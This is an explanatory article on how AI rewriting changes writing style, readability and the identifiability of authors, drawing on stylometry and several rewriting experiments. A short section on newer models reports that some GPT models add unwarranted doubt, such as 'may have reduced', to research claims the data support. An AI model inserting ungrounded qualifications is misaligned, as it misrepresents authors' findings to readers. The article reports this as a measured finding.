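# AI rewriting, individual writing style and clarity

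## What style, clarity and accessibility mean, and how they are measured

In AI rewriting, a person gives a finished human draft to a language model, which returns a new version. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The request is usually short. For an experiment on personal stories, *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) used "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning" as a typical request, and "Please rewrite the following story" as one that doesn't mention quality. Neither request specifies a reader, a purpose or a fault to fix, so the model's training largely determines what counts as an improvement.

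Unlike a spelling checker, which flags individual words and leaves the rest of the draft alone, a language model takes in the whole draft and generates a complete new text. Any word can change, although the model may reproduce some sentences exactly.

"Improving" a draft can mean several things, including correcting it and polishing it. A draft might contain the sentence "Me and Dana was late cause the bus didn't come, and I'm not sorry." Correcting it repairs the errors and keeps the writer's other choices, which gives "Dana and I were late because the bus didn't come, and I'm not sorry." Polishing also makes the prose smoother and more correct, without adapting it for less expert readers, and might give "Dana and I arrived late because the bus never came, but I do not regret it." The line between the two isn't firm, because "me and Dana was" may be a mistake or may be how the writer talks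 and wants to sound.

Simplification instead aims to help readers who would struggle with the original. For example, a lease might say, "The tenant shall indemnify the landlord against claims arising from the tenant's negligence." A simplified version could say, "If you are careless and someone claims money from the landlord because of it, you must cover the cost." *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025) traces the idea to earlier work that either restructured sentences or swapped hard words for easier ones. It lists people with language disabilities, language learners and non-native speakers among those simplification may help.

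### Style, register and voice

Researchers on rewriting measure style as a writer's habits of wording, grammar and punctuation. *Keywords in Creative Writing* counts every decision a writer makes as part of style, even the choice of a colon over a dash. A stylistic marker is one countable feature of style, such as contractions or commas per 100 words.

Register is the kind of language that suits a situation. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* gives the example of "Ok, see ya later", which is a normal way to end a conversation but an almost inconceivable way to end a textbook. In their scheme, the features of a register serve a function. People in conversation often say "I" and "you", for example, because they are talking to each other. The features of a style reflect aesthetic preferences associated with particular authors or periods. The same feature can belong to both, which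 makes style harder to measure. "I can't stop crying" and "I cannot stop crying" mean the same thing, but van Nuenen notes that the second is more formal and less immediate, so a count of contractions cannot separate a writer's preference for "can't" from the informality of the occasion.

Voice is the impression of a particular person that style gives a reader. Matsuda (2011), in *Voice in Digital Discourse*, describes it as "the quality that makes impersonation or 'mimicking' possible". A comedian can impersonate a celebrity with only a few characteristic features, used consistently. Matsuda also holds that voice arises from the writer's self-image, the traces of that image in the text, and what readers make of those traces, so nobody can count it directly. *Voice markers in writing* points out that researchers do not agree on which linguistic features mark voice, and van Nuenen accordingly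 treats contractions, pronouns and other markers as proxies. A large change in a marker is good evidence that style has changed, but it does not show whether a reader would notice.

### How small words identify a writer

Function words, which are small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but", are among the least noticeable features of a text, yet they work best for telling writers apart. *Function Words in Authorship Attribution* (Kestemont, 2014) contrasts them with content words, noting that new nouns appear every day but new prepositions hardly ever do. It cites an estimate that less than 0.04 per cent of our vocabulary supplies over half the words of daily speech, so even a short text contains many function words to count. All writers of English must use the same ones, and the rate of "of" depends far less on the topic than the rate of "mortgage" does. A forger will copy a writer's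 favourite odd adjective but overlook the prepositions. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) adds that writers find it hard to regulate such frequent choices consistently.

Authorship attribution means identifying the writer of a text from its style by comparing it with known samples. Its statistical form goes back to Mosteller and Wallace's study of the Federalist Papers, and its standard baseline, according to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), is a measure that John Burrows introduced in 2002 under the name Delta. The analyst first counts the most frequent words in the disputed text and in each candidate's known writing, and turns the counts into rates. For each word the analyst then subtracts the average rate in the whole collection and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rates spread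 around that average. The result is a z-score: +1 means that a text uses the word one standard deviation more than usual. This step stops "the", which is everywhere, from swamping "but". Delta is the average gap between two texts' z-scores, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Delta(D, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(D) − zᵢ(A)|

Here D is the disputed text, A is the candidate's known writing, and n is the number of words compared. Suppose the comparison uses only two words, "of" and "but". If the disputed text scores +1.0 and −0.5 and one candidate scores +0.8 and −0.7, both gaps are 0.2, so Delta is 0.2. If a second candidate scores −0.4 and +0.9, both gaps are 1.4, so Delta is 1.4 and the analyst prefers the first candidate. Real comparisons use dozens or hundreds of words.

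Identifying a text's author is broadly a solved problem when there is a fixed list of candidates and plenty of text from each. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* lists the cases that remain hard: the true author may be missing from the list, the known and disputed texts may belong to different genres, or the text may be very short. Van Nuenen gives 2,500 to 5,000 words as the usual recommendation for Delta, which is longer than most emails. For shorter texts, analysts often use character n-grams, which are overlapping strings of a few characters. For example, "can't" contains the three-character strings "can", "an'" and "n't", so counting n-grams captures contractions, punctuation and word endings as well as fragments of content words. A page also contains many more n-grams than whole words.

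Punctuation and contractions can also help identify who wrote a text. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, describes a forensic case in which investigators suspected that a man had sent messages from his teenage lover's phone. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard examined choices such as "isn't" or "aint" and found the messages more consistent with the man's habits than with hers. This kind of analysis measures how often a writer picks one form where either would fit. Contractions per 100 words is a cruder measure because it also falls when a text has fewer places to contract.

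It is better established that these methods work than why they do. Many analysts attribute their success to subconscious habits. Kestemont mentions a puzzle in which people counting the letter "f" in a sentence tend to miss those in "of", but adds that this shows inattention in readers, which may or may not carry over to writers. Grieve is more sceptical, because writers of carefully edited prose have read every "the" many times, and a habit can be subconscious without being unique.

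Grieve proposes instead that authors write in subtly different registers even when the task is the same. Grieve tested this on 260 opinion articles by William Hague and Charles Moore, columnists at the same British newspaper with similar ages, education and politics. Hague used "to", "and" and "be" more, while Moore used "was", "I" and "it" more. Grieve applied a statistical method to the rates of the 50 most common function words to find which ones rise and fall together. On the strongest dimension, over nine in ten of each man's articles fell on his own side of zero. A separate analysis of grammatical features suggested that this is because Moore tends to tell stories and Hague tends to expound.

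If Grieve is right, a rewrite that changes a text's register also changes the evidence of who wrote it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) states that attribution relies on the assumption that the characteristic features of a person's writing recur stably enough across texts to allow comparison. Rewriting changes these features, which puts the assumption in doubt.

### What "less distinctive" can mean

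Distinctiveness is how well one writer's style can be told from other writers' styles. People who complain that rewritten texts have lost it may mean quite different changes. A toy example with a single marker, contractions, distinguishes these changes. Ada uses 2 contractions per 100 words, Ben uses 5 and Cleo uses 8. The average is 5, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. Each writer then has a text rewritten.

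| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Shift | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Compression | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Compression, order lost | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 |

A shift is a change in the average of a marker across many texts. Here all three writers have become more formal by the same amount, so they are as far apart as before. The shift can still cause a text to be attributed to the wrong writer. Ben's rewritten text, at 3, is now closer to Ada's old drafts than to his own, and Cleo's, at 6, is closer to Ben's old drafts than to Cleo's. An analyst who knew about the rewriting could still identify all three writers by comparing each text with rewritten samples from each of them.

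Compression is a fall in the spread of a marker, which makes texts more alike. If the writers' counts are compressed to 4, 5 and 6, their order stays the same, and one could still tell them apart if each writer's count were the same in every text. But every writer's count varies, and if Ada's varies by one or two from text to text, a gap of one between her and Ben does little to distinguish them.

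When the counts become 5, 4 and 6, the spread is just as small, but Ada's count is now higher than Ben's. No uniform correction, such as adding a constant or stretching the scale, can restore the original order. The rewrite has removed part of the information this marker gave about who wrote what. Other markers may still contain that information, so researchers test recognition on many features at once.

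Studies of rewriting usually report shifts as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The shift in the table has a d of about −0.8, while both compressed rows have a d of zero because the average did not change. Van Nuenen divides by the standard deviation between texts for some markers and by the standard deviation of the individual changes for others, so values from the two methods are not directly comparable.

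All of this assumes that the rewritten text keeps the draft's content. Researchers commonly check this with semantic similarity, a score of how close two texts are in meaning. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. For comparison, with the model van Nuenen used, random pairs of stories averaged 0.22 and pairs from the same source averaged 0.28.

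A rewrite can score high and still contain a serious error, because dropping one "not" reverses a claim but leaves most of the text unchanged. Guidroz and colleagues describe a finer check, in which a model splits the original into separate claims, looks for each one in the rewrite, and records what is missing, new or distorted. They deduct 2 points for a lost claim and 4 for an invented falsehood.

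### Three senses of clarity

When people praise a text as "clear", they often mean that it has no errors or awkward transitions and nothing that makes a reader stop. Researchers mostly measure this kind of clarity by asking people to rate a text. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel et al., 2025) argues for measuring ease during reading, by recording how long readers' eyes rest on each word, which words they skip and how often they go back. Ratings capture readers' impressions and eye movements capture their effort, but neither shows what readers understood, since they can read a well-made paragraph easily and still misunderstand it.

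A second sense is a good score on a readability formula, which is a calculation from surface features of a text. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, gives as:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A result of 8 means that the text suits American eighth graders. The older Flesch Reading Ease score uses the same two counts with different weights, and a higher score means an easier text. The weights came from regression, which found the combination of these two signs of difficulty that best predicted how well readers had understood a set of passages.

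Sentence length and syllable count are easy to change without making a text clearer. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 9.9. If an editor splits every sentence in half and keeps the same average number of syllables per word, the score falls to 6.0, even if the editor has removed every "because" that linked a claim to its reason. Shuffling the words within each sentence into nonsense doesn't change the score. "Tort" counts as easy because it has one syllable, even for readers who don't know the word. Replacing "can't" with "cannot" five times per 100 words adds about 0.6 of a grade, though few readers would find the text any harder.

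Specialists have long known about these weaknesses. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, notes that the formulas are insensitive to grammar and to how a text is organised, can be gamed, and agree only weakly with human judgement. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, examined the reasons people gave for judging an explanation easy or hard, and found that they mentioned wording most often. People also mentioned examples and analogies, the amount of detail, and the stage of schooling at which a topic belongs, which the Flesch formulas don't measure.

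The third sense is comprehension, meaning what readers can correctly answer about a text after reading it. It comes closest to what most people want from clear writing, and simplification can raise it. It is also the most expensive to measure, and a test covers only the points its questions address. If a simplified leaflet omits a side effect and no question asks about side effects, the omission will not lower the score. Readers who already know the subject can answer without the text, and those who keep the text in front of them may find the answer without understanding much of the rest. A comprehension score therefore depends on the questions and the readers as well as the text.

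### Access for readers and access for writers

Accessibility is how many people can use or write a text despite limits of expertise, language or disability. Biber and Conrad distinguish between understanding a variety of language, which gives people access to information, and producing it, which lets them take part in the communities that use it. A patient with a discharge letter full of abbreviations needs the first kind of access, and simplification can help. A chemist who knows her subject but has never learned to write a journal article in English needs the second. She is more likely to ask for polishing, although other chemists might have understood her draft without it.

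Losing individual style matters differently for the two kinds of access. Few people will miss the doctor's voice when the discharge letter is simplified. The chemist may partly want her writing to be less distinctive, because departing from the conventions of academic prose can mark a writer as an outsider and reduce her credibility, as Matsuda notes. Comprehension tests don't measure that benefit, so evidence of access for writers has to come from other measures, such as how long the writing took, what grade an assessor gave it, or whether a journal accepted it.

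## Controlled rewriting experiments: what language models change in a text

In a controlled rewriting experiment, a researcher measures a human draft, asks a language model to rewrite it, and measures the result in the same way. Each text serves as its own control. The writer, occasion and story stay the same, so any change comes from the rewriting. Comparing posts by bloggers who use a model with posts by bloggers who don't would not isolate the model's effect on style, because the two groups may also differ in age, subject and skill.

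If a draft has 4 contractions per 100 words and its rewrite has 3, the change is −1, regardless of how often other people use contractions. The average of these changes over hundreds of texts is the overall shift. Comparing the spread of contraction rates before and after rewriting shows whether the texts became more alike in this respect.

### What changed in 300 personal stories

Van Nuenen's experiment, which appeared in April 2026, used EmpathicStories, a collection of 1,568 first-person accounts. They include Reddit posts, Facebook confessions, transcribed interviews from a road trip, and written recollections from the Hippocorpus dataset. After excluding stories shorter than 150 words, van Nuenen drew 300 at random, keeping each source's share the same. The stories averaged 244 words.

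OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. Two prompts simply asked the models to "improve" or "rewrite" the story. The third also asked them to preserve its voice: "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone." Van Nuenen compared the drafts and rewrites on 13 markers. With the plain "improve" prompt, the averages across the three models were as follows.

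| Marker | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text taken up by the 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Share of function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Honoré's R (rises with words used only once) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character strings | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Yule's K (rises with repetition) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
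| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

Lexical diversity here is measured by MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before it repeats too many of them. A program goes through the text, dividing the number of different words by the total number of words so far. This ratio starts at 1 and falls as words recur. When it drops to 0.72, the program records the number of words in that stretch and starts again. MTLD in the drafts was about 50 words, so a 53% rise takes it to roughly 75.

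Honoré's R needs more caution. Its formula is

R = 100 × log N / (1 − V₁/V)

where N is the number of words, V the number of different words and V₁ the number that occur only once. Take a 244-word story with 140 different words, 100 of which occur once. If a rewrite of the same length has 145 different words and 110 of them occur once, R goes up by 18%, although the vocabulary has grown by less than 4%. The 33% rise in the table therefore doesn't mean that the rewrites had a third more vocabulary.

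The increase in dashes also looks larger than it is, because most drafts had none. Still, the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%, which readers could well notice.

Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models. The average absolute change was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Repeating the rewriting on 50 of the stories gave similar values for most markers. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made little difference to the pattern.

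Several of the 13 markers on which the models agree measure nearly the same thing, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. A text that repeats fewer words tends to score higher on MTLD and Honoré's R and lower on Yule's K, and the 50 most common words tend to make up a smaller share of it. The models also reached the result in different ways. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences and ended up with four or five fewer per story, while Claude added nine. Claude's average sentence length rose too, so its rewrites must have been longer than the drafts, and part of the change in its style comes from new material.

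Contractions are the least uniform marker. Van Nuenen reports a steep fall in the transcribed interviews (d = −1.15), a moderate one in Reddit posts (−0.53) and almost none in the Hippocorpus recollections (−0.11). In a separate breakdown for GPT-5.4, however, contractions rise in both the recollections and the Reddit posts. Van Nuenen suggests that models move texts towards a common register, making formal texts less formal and informal ones more formal. The rise in the Reddit posts doesn't fit that explanation, because they started with the most contractions (4.2 per 100 words, against 2.8 in the recollections) and should have lost some.

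Results from other kinds of text are even less consistent. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) edit human texts from Wikipedia, the how-to site WikiHow, Reddit and abstracts of research papers. They used 31 prompts, from fixing grammar to adding detail, and analysed 273,420 edited texts. Lexical diversity, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, rose only slightly (d = +0.24). The strongest effect was a fall in the share of content words (d = −3.10), whereas in van Nuenen's stories the share of function words fell.

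Shan and colleagues' d of −3.10 shows that almost every text moved in the same direction, but the movement itself may have been small, because they divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. They also counted punctuation marks in the total number of words, so each added comma slightly lowered the share of content words. The choice of texts probably matters as well. Abstracts and encyclopedia articles are already dense with content words, so a model can make them flow better by adding "that", "which" and "of", while a chatty personal story has many small words that a model can cut. This explanation is a guess, but the conflicting results are still a good reason not to treat van Nuenen's table as a description of AI editing in general. Results also differed among the three models Shan and colleagues tested. GPT-oss-120B made the use of words within a text more even, while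 the three models on average made it less even.

### "I can't stop crying"

One of van Nuenen's stories is by someone who has just left school and whose relationship has ended. The draft describes the break-up in one long sentence that runs from "good terms" through the phone call and the couple's arguments to "but I'm absolutely broken". When asked to improve the story, GPT-5.4 made it easier to follow. It split that sentence into three, the last of which is "Even so, I am absolutely broken", and corrected "reoccurring" to "recurring" and "everyday" to "every day".

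The draft ends, "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." The rewrite has "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The facts are the same, but the rewrite replaces "I'm", which states a condition, with "I feel", which reports a feeling. It also adds a comma that puts a pause between the hurt and the crying, and changes "can't" to "cannot", which few people say while crying. In Van Nuenen's reading, the draft's breathless syntax conveys that the writer is overwhelmed, and the rewrite turns it into orderly reflection.

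GPT-5.4 also changed the present tense to the past. "We have a reoccurring issue we argue over" became "there was a recurring issue", and the boyfriend went from "the main person I talk to" to someone the writer "talked to". This corrects a mistake by the standards of written English, but the mistake may have been informative, because it suggests that the writer hasn't yet got used to the relationship being over. A copy-editor would face the same choice, and leaving the mistake alone isn't obviously right.

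Van Nuenen chose this story because its changes were large, so it is not a typical case. To see whether narrators step back from events across the whole collection, van Nuenen counted five further features:

| Feature | "Improve" prompt (d) | Voice-preserving prompt (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with verbs of action or perception, such as "walk" or "see" | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| "I" or "we" followed directly by such a verb | −0.29 | −0.20 |
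| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Causal connectives, such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Abstract nouns, such as "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 |

The rewritten narrators spend less time inside the events and more time looking back on them. They also explain less, and an abstract noun such as "realization" often replaces the draft's chain of reasons. These effects are smaller than those on vocabulary, and the evidence that the narrators use fewer causal connectives is the weakest. Van Nuenen counted connectives per sentence, so a model that splits sentences lowers the rate even if it keeps every "because", and in the break-up story GPT-5.4 added one.

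### Why asking for the author's voice helps only partly

The shift was about the same when the prompt said "rewrite" instead of "improve". The average change over all models was 1.16 with "rewrite" and 1.11 with "improve", and every marker moved in the same direction. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average to 0.76, 32% less than with "improve". The change fell from 0.60 to 0.37 for GPT-5.4, from 1.29 to 0.93 for Claude and from 1.45 to 0.97 for Gemini. Even with this request, Claude and Gemini changed the stories more than GPT-5.4 did without it.

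The prompt reduced the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but it reduced the effects on first-person pronouns and the share of function words by only 10 to 15%. Lexical diversity still rose by 35%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds, such as emotion words and longer words, than over what it removes, such as "I" and "of".

Two markers count against van Nuenen's account. The models remove contractions by default, but with the voice-preserving prompt the average change was about zero, and GPT-5.4 and Claude added a few. The models also increase lexical diversity, and it kept rising under that prompt. The models may instead preserve features that people commonly associate with a personal voice, such as contractions and plain words, but not features that few people notice, such as the rate of "of". First-person pronouns fit van Nuenen's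 account better, since they are easy to notice and the models removed them anyway. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no prompt named the individual features to keep.

If the second account is even partly right, AI rewriting is a problem for anyone who wants to remain identifiable, because function words are among the best evidence of who wrote a text.

Asking the model to preserve voice can also backfire. In another story, the writer notices that a stranger on a chat server has taken the name "disgusting trash", and messages them to ask if they are okay. Claude, told to preserve the voice, wrote "Something inside me shifted" and "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." It also gave the narrator a lifelong "almost instinctive need" to see other people doing well. The draft's narrator was just pleased to have made someone's day better, and said so with an exclamation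 mark, while Claude's is "quietly happy". The rewritten narrator sounds like a different person. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because the instruction to preserve voice and tone replaced one to preserve meaning. A prompt that asked for both would have been a fairer test.

### Whether rewritten texts become more alike

Van Nuenen tested for compression with Levene's test, which checks whether texts in one group typically fall further from the middle of their group than texts in another. Claude's rewrites with the "improve" prompt varied less than the drafts on 45 of 58 style features (78%), compared with 74% for Gemini's and 60% for GPT-5.4's.

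With the voice-preserving prompt, Claude's rewrites varied less on 55 of the 58 features. The median fall in variance was 34%, compared with 26% under the plain prompt, and the overall distance of texts from their common centre shrank by 16% rather than 9%. Claude therefore changed the stories less on average than it did under the plain prompt, but made them more alike. This would happen if Claude applied the same version of a heartfelt personal voice to every story. Van Nuenen similarly speculates that the prompt draws the model's attention to voice, which it then "corrects". With the other two models, the voice-preserving prompt reduced variation little or no more than the plain prompt did.

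Van Nuenen also tried to match rewrites to their drafts. A program reduced each text to a few numbers, mainly the variety of its two-, three- and four-character strings and its average word length, and then matched each rewrite to the nearest of the 300 drafts. The match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. A version based on word frequencies and vocabulary was correct for 15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%, respectively.

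These low scores don't prove that the rewrites erased the differences between writers. The program compared rewrites directly with drafts, so a uniform shift in style could lower the scores even if those differences remained. Each story was also treated as a separate source, so there is no figure for how often the method would link two untouched stories by the same person. The program also deliberately ignored content. Average semantic similarity between draft and rewrite was between 0.84 and 0.90, so a reader with both sets of stories could presumably match most of them from the events alone.

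Of the three models, GPT-5.4 seems to have changed the drafts least on most of these measures, but it made them the most predictable. Van Nuenen used GPT-2, a much older language model, to calculate each text's perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict each next word. The drafts averaged 22.8, Gemini's rewrites 21.8, Claude's 20.7 and GPT-5.4's 17.7. A richer vocabulary therefore need not make a text more individual, since a word can be new to the story and still be easy for a language model to predict.

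In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tested compression with more texts and older models. For the controlled part, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from arXiv, a repository of research papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They used a "rephrase" prompt and a grammar prompt. The grammar prompt was broad, since it also covered "other revisions that are necessary".

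Sourati and colleagues gave each text a score for writing complexity by averaging five measures. Four concern vocabulary: the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same, the unpredictability of word choice, the ratio of different words to all words, and the number of words that occur once. The fifth is the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its subject. They then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting. Their headline result is a fall of 21 to 50%, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, repeats it without exceptions. The full results are more mixed:

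| Model and prompt | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

With the grammar prompt, Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied. The increase fell just short of significance on Levene's test (p = 0.066), but it counted as reliable when Sourati and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the texts thousands of times. The same model produced both the largest decrease in variation in the table and the only increase, so the prompt and the type of text affect the result.

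They also chose these two kinds of text because they had found the strongest links with AI use there earlier in their research. When they repeated the test on other collections, speeches from the US Congress became much more uniform, and Gemini's rephrasing cut the variance by more than half. Students' stream-of-consciousness essays hardly changed when GPT-3.5 rewrote them with either prompt. For short essays reacting to news articles, none of the six combinations of model and prompt gave a significant result.

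Sourati and colleagues tried ten further prompts on GPT-3.5 alone, and the results are the best evidence that compression doesn't depend on one target style. Two of these prompts, "academic" and "plain language", push a text in opposite directions. In their example of a story about someone tied to a chair, the academic version ends with "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained", while the plain one has "I could still turn my body side to side". Yet both prompts lowered the variance. The academic prompt lowered it by 22% for abstracts and 18% for Reddit stories, and the plain language prompt by 32% and 27%.

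The complexity score covers only part of style, because it leaves out punctuation, contractions and the rates of individual function words. It is also sensitive to length, because short texts repeat fewer words than long ones. If a model brings texts closer to the same length, their scores will become more alike even if the writing is otherwise just as varied. Van Nuenen's MTLD is less sensitive to length.

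### Language models and older writing tools

Software that rephrased sentences existed before ChatGPT, so some of these effects may predate it. Wang and Spitz (2025), in *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, compared four writing tools (Grammarly, Wordtune, Quillbot and Rephrase) with six language models. Their 819 paragraphs came from novels, research papers, news, encyclopedias, manuals, social media, speeches and interviews, and most dated from before 2010. The models received five neutral prompts. For the tools, one of the researchers accepted every suggestion, taking the first when there were several.

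One of Wang and Spitz's measures is the vocabulary overlap between a draft and its rewrite, which is the number of words the two share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. If each version has 50 different words and they share 30, the overlap is 30/70, or 0.43. Wang and Spitz left out very common words, so the measure compares content words. The overlap was 0.90 for Grammarly, 0.71 for Wordtune, and below 0.6 for every other tool and model.

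The tools averaged 0.94 on semantic similarity and the models 0.91, but GPT-4o mini matched the tools' average and Rephrase scored lower than most of the models. It probably matters more whether the software proposes local changes, as Grammarly mostly does, or rewrites the whole paragraph than whether it is a tool or a model.

Wang and Spitz also counted the number of different words in the whole collection. The three small open-weight models reduced this vocabulary by 18% (Llama 3 8B), 20% (Aya-23) and 29% (Qwen 2.5), partly because they also shortened the texts, Aya-23 by a quarter. GPT-4o mini reduced the vocabulary by 2%, about the same as the average tool, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek increased it by nearly 5%.

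Gemini expanded the vocabulary of the speeches by 16% and that of the novels by 14%, but the vocabulary of the whole collection by less than 5%. If a model adds "resilient" to both a speech and a novel, each gains a new word, but their combined vocabulary grows by only one word, and the two texts now share one more word. Wang and Spitz infer that the models move all kinds of writing towards their own default vocabulary. This inference isn't certain, because the numbers would be similar if the words Gemini added to speeches already occurred in, say, the human-written news articles. If correct, it would explain why van Nuenen found stories that had a more varied vocabulary but were harder to tell apart.

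However, one study found that, by one measure, rewriting increased the variety of meaning. Wang and Spitz compared the lists of numbers that language models use to represent each word's meaning in context, and these lists varied more for words in the models' rewrites than for words in the drafts.

### Newer models

There is little evidence on models released since mid-2026, and it concerns a different habit, adding ungrounded qualifications. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026) tested how often GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 do this when they rewrite paragraphs from research papers. For example, a model might change "The treatment reduced errors" to "The treatment may have reduced errors in this setting", although the data gave no reason for the extra doubt.

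OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 rarely did this. It became more common with GPT-5.4 and clear with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which added at least one such qualification to 40 to 60% of the paragraphs analysing results. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none, and xAI's Grok did so mainly in discussion sections. An author who switched from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have ended up with more timid prose without changing the prompt. Van Nuenen's rankings may also be out of date already. GPT-5.4 made the smallest changes in March 2026, but that is weak evidence about how much GPT-6 Astra changes a text.

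### What readers would notice and writers would accept

None of these experiments tested whether ordinary readers could tell the difference. In van Nuenen's study, a draft of a Reddit story of average length had about ten contractions, so a 31% cut removes about three. The average story also went from 8 commas to 13. Some readers would sense a change in tone, while others would see only a tidier text. Van Nuenen acknowledges that it is unclear which changes people notice.

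The experiments also took the model's first answer as the final text. Writers can reject that answer, ask again, or copy only part of it, and Sourati and colleagues note that such selective use could change the size of the effect. The measured shifts are therefore closer to what happens when someone pastes in a draft and sends the result unread. More careful writers would probably undo some changes and miss others. The person who wrote the break-up story might well put back "can't", but would be much less likely to notice that the most common words appeared slightly less often.

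## Recognition tests: whether the writer can still be identified after rewriting

A rewrite can change a dozen stylistic markers and still leave the writer identifiable, because other habits may survive. To test this directly, researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on texts whose writers they know. They then give it new texts by the same people, both in the original and as rewritten by a language model. If the classifier identifies the right writer less often for the rewrites, the model has changed something the classifier relied on. Van Nuenen's matching of rewrites to drafts was a rough version of this test, with only one text per source.

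The categories can also be groups of people, such as native speakers of Japanese or members of a political party. These tests measure whether a text still carries information about its writer's background, even if nobody could name the writer.

### Fifty bloggers and a writing assistant

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested individual writers. They measure the loss with what they call the Idiolect Erasure Rate (IER), an idiolect being one person's habitual way of using a language:

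IER = acc(f(xᵢ), aᵢ) − acc(f(g(xᵢ)), aᵢ)

Here xᵢ are texts new to the classifier f, aᵢ are their authors, and g is the assistant that rewrites the texts under a particular prompt. "Acc" is accuracy, the share of texts that f attributes to the right author. The rate is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the rewrites, in percentage points.

The texts were blog posts by 50 people, emails by 20 people at the energy company Enron, and news articles by 25 Reuters journalists. All the texts predate generative AI. Each author contributed four test texts on average, and the texts averaged 190 words.

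Malik and Awan used two kinds of classifier. One counts short strings of characters, single words and pairs of words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network designed for identifying authors. It converts each text into a list of numbers, averages the lists for an author's known texts into a profile, and assigns a new text to the nearest profile. The main assistant was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model prompted to rewrite for clarity and professionalism.

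| Texts | Guessing | Counting classifier, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 2% | 81.0% → 42.5% | 81.5% → 15.0% |
| Enron emails | 5% | 93.8% → 65.1% | 71.3% → 18.8% |
| Reuters news | 4% | 91.0% → 81.0% | 71.0% → 70.0% |

On the blogs, LUAR identified the right author for 163 of the 200 original posts (81.5%) and 30 of the rewrites (15%), a drop of 66.5 percentage points. Guessing among 50 authors would be right 2% of the time, so rewriting removed 84% of LUAR's original 79.5-point advantage over guessing.

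The same rewrites lowered the counting classifier's accuracy by only 38.5 points, although it had started at almost the same level. A rate of 66.5 therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of a blogger's style has gone. Malik and Awan stress that the rate describes a combination of assistant, prompt, classifier and texts.

LUAR lost 58.5 points on blogs and 53.8 on emails with GPT-4o mini as the assistant, and 60.5 and 52.5 with Gemini Flash, so the small model did not cause the large losses. These models are now old, though, and van Nuenen's comparison suggests that results for newer ones could vary widely.

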